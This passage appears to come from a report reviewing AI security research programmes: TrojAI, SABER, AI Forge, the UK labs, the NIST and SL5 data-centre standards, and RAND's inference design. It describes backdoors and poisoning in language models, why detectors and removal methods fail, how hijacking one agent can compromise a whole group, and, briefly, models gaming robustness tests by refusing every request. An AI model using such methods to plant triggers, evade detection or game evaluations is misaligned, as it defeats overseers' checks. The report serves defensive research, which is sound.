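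Clean models also caused problems for detectors. If most cows in a classifier's training images are on grass, the classifier may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can mistake that shortcut for a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans. They make sabotage harder to prove, but finding them is still useful because an attacker can exploit them just as well as planted ones.

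Removing backdoors remains an unsolved problem. Selective Amnesia, one of the more promising methods, trains the model on wrongly labelled examples so that it forgets both its skills and the backdoor, then retrains it on correct ones. The retraining restores the useful skills but tends not to restore the backdoor. Such methods made triggers work less often while keeping most of the model's accuracy, but nobody could guarantee that a treated model was free of backdoors.

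The testers also looked inside a small language model for a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler features, on all 12 layers, but could not identify a feature that belonged to the backdoor. Simpler probes did detect active backdoors, but the testers had to train them on examples containing the trigger, which a real defender would not have.

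IARPA keeps its budget secret, so outsiders cannot compare what TrojAI cost with what it found. The programme published its test models, which other researchers still use, and was unusually frank about its failures. Reese and colleagues write that language models have made traditional detection methods obsolete, and that the programme did very little work on models above seven billion parameters, reasoning models or agents. They also say it felt as though TrojAI was "ending too soon". The programme spent its first years on image classifiers and small language models because researchers could get access to them. Meta's release of Llama in 2023 allowed it to start on large language models.

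TrojAI's main practical result may be that agencies now have good reason not to rely on a backdoor scan alone when they download an open-weight model. Without the hidden test models, a vendor could have sold them a scan based on a perfect score on easy backdoors.

### SABER

DARPA's current programme on military AI is SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). Researchers have mostly tested attacks in simulations or controlled physical settings, so the operational risks to battlefield AI "remain largely unknown", according to DARPA's *SABER*. The programme is assembling a red team to attack ground vehicles and drones that the armed forces could field within one to three years.

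Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, wants to know how an enemy could combine different kinds of attack. An enemy might, for instance, jam a vehicle's satellite navigation so that the vehicle depends on its cameras, then put a misleading pattern in their view. A laboratory test of the pattern alone would not show the combined effect.

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that SABER has one 24-month phase and that DARPA asked for proposals only on techniques and tools for attacking AI. The programme therefore mostly leaves defences to others, though one contractor, Kitware, says it will also develop protective techniques. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, planning takes four months and the first operational stage takes nine, with four exercises to establish baselines for attackers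 and defenders and to test uncrewed ground vehicles repeatedly.

DARPA does not seem to have published any exercise results, and it may be too early for them. BAE Systems' $3.9 million contract became public in February 2026 (Military Aerospace, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026), and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. If the programme's schedule began with either contract, the first operational stage would end between March and June 2027.

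### AI Forge

AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation and CAISI, is a broader programme set out in June 2026. *AI Forge*, the guide for applicants, lists 15 challenges, five each on interpretability (finding out why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping AI systems to their operators' intentions) and adversarial robustness. Eight frontier AI companies and AI chiefs from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the challenges at a workshop in January 2026. The agencies will revise the list every six months.

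The university teams will get access to frontier-scale models and computing. This is probably the programme's best feature, because academics have mostly had to study models much smaller than the ones they worry about, as TrojAI's teams did.

The first item on the robustness list is compromised training data. Developers cannot check everything in a dataset gathered from the internet, so the agencies want training methods that limit the harm poisoned documents can do. One known method divides the data into many parts, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote, so each poisoned document corrupts at most one vote. But 250 poisoned documents could corrupt up to 250 votes, and each vote switched from the right answer to the wrong one narrows the gap by two, so the result would be certain only if the right answer led by more than 500 votes. That would require training more than 500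 frontier models, which nobody can afford.

The next challenge concerns attackers who keep interacting with a system and learn from each reply, possibly using an AI to send thousands of probes a second. Researchers are to build defences that recognise a campaign from the pattern of requests and respond in proportion, so that attacks take more resources. Companies already do similar work. OpenAI trains its models against an AI attacker, and Anthropic looks for distillation spread across hundreds of accounts. The agencies say they want to complement commercial work, but it is not yet clear whether this challenge will do so.

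In a group of agents, one hijacked agent can mislead the rest, and the agencies want protocols that let the group finish its mission anyway. Computer scientists proved in 1980 that members exchanging ordinary messages can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than a third of them are corrupt, so a group of ten can tolerate three. If all ten agents run the same model, however, an instruction that hijacks one will probably hijack the others and exceed that limit.

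The fourth challenge is to protect systems that keep learning after deployment. An enemy could feed such a system misleading examples for months, perhaps by driving harmless vehicles with a certain marking past its drones until the software learned to ignore the marking. Researchers are to find ways to tell such manipulation apart from ordinary changes in the world, and to remove its effects without retraining the whole model. The agencies have decided that the benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks. That may be right for a jamming detector that must keep up with new signals, but for many systems it would be safer and cheaper to update the model at base after someone has checked the data.

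The last challenge is measurement, and the others depend on it. The agencies want common definitions of attacks, test sets that reflect realistic attackers, and results repeatable enough for officials to use when deciding whether to approve a system. GARD's designers were also trying to fix weak testing in 2019.

### Programmes in Britain

In November 2024 the British government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research, with £8.22 million of initial public money. It brings together the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the defence science laboratory, the AI Security Institute and universities including Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. This gives researchers a way to get the intelligence services' knowledge about attackers, which universities usually lack.

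Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is spending far more, £59 million, on Safeguarded AI, a programme whose researchers want mathematical proof that an AI system will stay within set limits. For example, an AI might propose a schedule for an electricity grid, and a separate program would check a proof that the schedule keeps every line below its maximum load. The proof is only as reliable as the mathematical description of the grid, and an attacker could try to falsify the readings used in that description. Both programmes are too young to have a record like TrojAI's.

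### Standards for AI data centres

Another line of work aims to protect model weights from theft. Guo and Tomlinson write in a NIST draft on AI data centres, open for comment from July to September 2026, that the field lacks its own established standards, guidelines and best practices. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) similarly concludes that the security standards data centres commonly use were not designed for AI training.

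Guo and Tomlinson mostly recommend familiar measures. They say operators should log every query and the model's answer, check every user and device continuously, use hardware that verifies software before it runs, and require a person to approve critical steps such as deploying a model. Some high-security sites could also limit how fast data enters and leaves. The draft specifies no numbers for any of these measures.

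It also covers only the computing environment, leaving the fence, the power and cooling systems, the suppliers and the staff to separate work. That division is sensible for engineering guidance, but a data centre could follow the whole document and remain open to the kinds of theft that have come to light. Linwei Ding was on Google's staff, and Fireworks was a supplier to the companies whose data it lost.

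A less obvious hazard in the draft is silent data corruption, in which a defective chip makes an arithmetic error without reporting it. Operators who find damage in a model therefore can't assume sabotage, and a saboteur could hope that they will blame the chips.

### The draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) comes from members of the SL5 Task Force, which wants AI companies to be able to withstand attacks from the most capable states by 2028 or 2029, and to switch on that protection within six months of deciding to. The first draft, from March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. It adds to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which many high-security organisations already follow.

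In the draft's design, the company develops its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, "weight enclaves" hold the machines that can read the weights. Engineers may run only tested and signed code in an enclave and may not program there interactively. Each enclave must fit in a single building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers must go on encrypted drives.

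Links between buildings on the wider network pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Two cleared people must be present in the protected areas at all times. These areas are shielded to contain the radio signals that computers give off, and wireless devices are not allowed.

The cap on outgoing data conflicts with training. Chips that train a model together exchange gradients, which contain one calculated adjustment per weight, so a full exchange is about as large as the model. At 8 bits per number, a cap of 1 megabit per second would delay a thief copying a trillion-parameter model for 93 days, but it would also make two buildings training that model wait 93 days for each exchange. Compression would shorten both delays. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might synchronise once a day using drives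 carried between sites, and they leave open whether long-distance links can ever be safe enough to make this unnecessary.

One of their two other major open questions is whether private companies can vet staff well enough without the government's legal powers and intelligence. The draft proposes five levels of vetting as the best private substitute for government clearances.

It is also unclear whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data. Under the SL5 draft, companies would hold all outside data in a separate staging area until software had screened it, and people would review what the software flagged. If software flagged one token in a thousand of the 14.8 trillion used to train DeepSeek's V3, reading the flagged text at 250 words a minute would take about 370 people a year. The draft allows a company to review a sample instead. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available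 screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so this part of SL5 depends on the kind of research that AI Forge is only now commissioning.

Suitable chips do not exist yet either. The draft calls for AI chips that can block access to their memory without relying on the computer around them, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on protections in the ordinary processor beside them. Researchers have repeatedly broken those protections. Chip makers need years to add the features the draft calls for, and companies have to ask for them while the chips are still being designed.

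Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic helped with the draft, as did a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA and two people from Irregular, the security company that did much of the expert rating work. Their involvement makes the proposals more practical but does not commit any company to follow them.

### RAND's design for running finished models

RAND addressed a narrower problem in August 2026 with its design for "secure inference data centers", which would run trained models but not train them. The design strictly partitions the system into sections that can exchange data only in a few defined ways. An attacker who takes over the section that receives users' questions should not be able to read the section that holds the model's weights.

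Some of the connections are data diodes, which carry data in one direction only. A simple version is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. No software fault can send data backwards, because the receiving end has no light source. A data centre that answers questions must both receive and send data, so its outgoing link has to carry little data and be closely checked, or a thief could hide the weights among the answers. RAND would use mathematical proof to verify the rules for passing data between sections.

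RAND says companies could build such a centre now with proven technology, which is plausible because the centre would do so little. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The weights would still have to come from a training site that might be less secure. Nobody has yet tested the idea against an attacker, since the next steps RAND proposes are detailed design and a prototype.

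Neither of these designs came out of a government programme. RAND paid for its study from its own income and philanthropic gifts, and a non-profit runs the SL5 Task Force. The task force does intend to propose research partnerships with agencies such as DARPA, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

### How the sums compare

Few of these programmes have published their full cost. The table puts the known figures next to two much larger ones.

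| Item | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| GARD | $10 million | Request for fiscal 2024, its last funded year |
| SABER | $7.9 million | The BAE Systems and Kitware contracts together |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research | £8.22 million | Initial British government funding |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | British programme |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $4.2 billion | Department of Defense request for fiscal 2027 |
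| Anthropic | $8.9 billion | Computing and infrastructure, first half of 2026 |

Anthropic was spending about $49 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The two SABER contracts together equal about four hours of that spending. If GARD had cost $10 million a year for five years, its total would have equalled about one day of it. Cloud companies are larger still, and some analysts expect their capital spending to pass $1 trillion by 2027, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*.

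The department's $4.2 billion request is for its own AI infrastructure, not security research. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports that all of it depends on a special budget law.

Comparing public programmes with the companies' computing bills overstates what the companies spend on security, because most of that money has nothing to do with it. Security budgets would be a fairer comparison, but the big AI companies do not seem to publish them. If Anthropic spent an amount equal to 1% of its computing bill on security, that would be $89 million in six months, almost nine times GARD's last annual request. Public programmes of this size can't pay to protect an industry, but they can produce knowledge and tools, which help only if the companies and the armed forces use them.

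### Measuring success

TrojAI comes closest to measuring its results properly, since outsiders could see each team's score on hidden models and the testers later investigated when the scores collapsed. GARD published a way to test defences but apparently no overall result. SABER's planned baselines would allow a before-and-after comparison, for example of how often the red team stops a vehicle from completing its mission. DARPA could publish the size of the change without revealing how the attacks work.

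AI Forge's guide defines success as new techniques plus a lasting partnership with shared tools, common standards and credible benchmarks. A programme could produce all of these without making any system harder to attack. In a stricter test, an independent team with a fixed budget would develop new attacks against a finished defence and publish how often the attacks succeed after one attempt and after a hundred. The team would also have to report how much the defence reduces ordinary accuracy, because a model can resist most attacks by refusing every request.

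The SL5 Task Force has set itself testable targets. A company that claims to be ready could run a drill to see whether switching on the protections takes six months or two years. An outside team could then try to reach the weights.

Showing that public money made the difference would be harder. A government programme could easily claim credit for progress that would have happened without it, such as the companies' own gains against prompt injection. Evidence of use would help settle this, but DARPA has not said which military systems, if any, now use GARD's tools.
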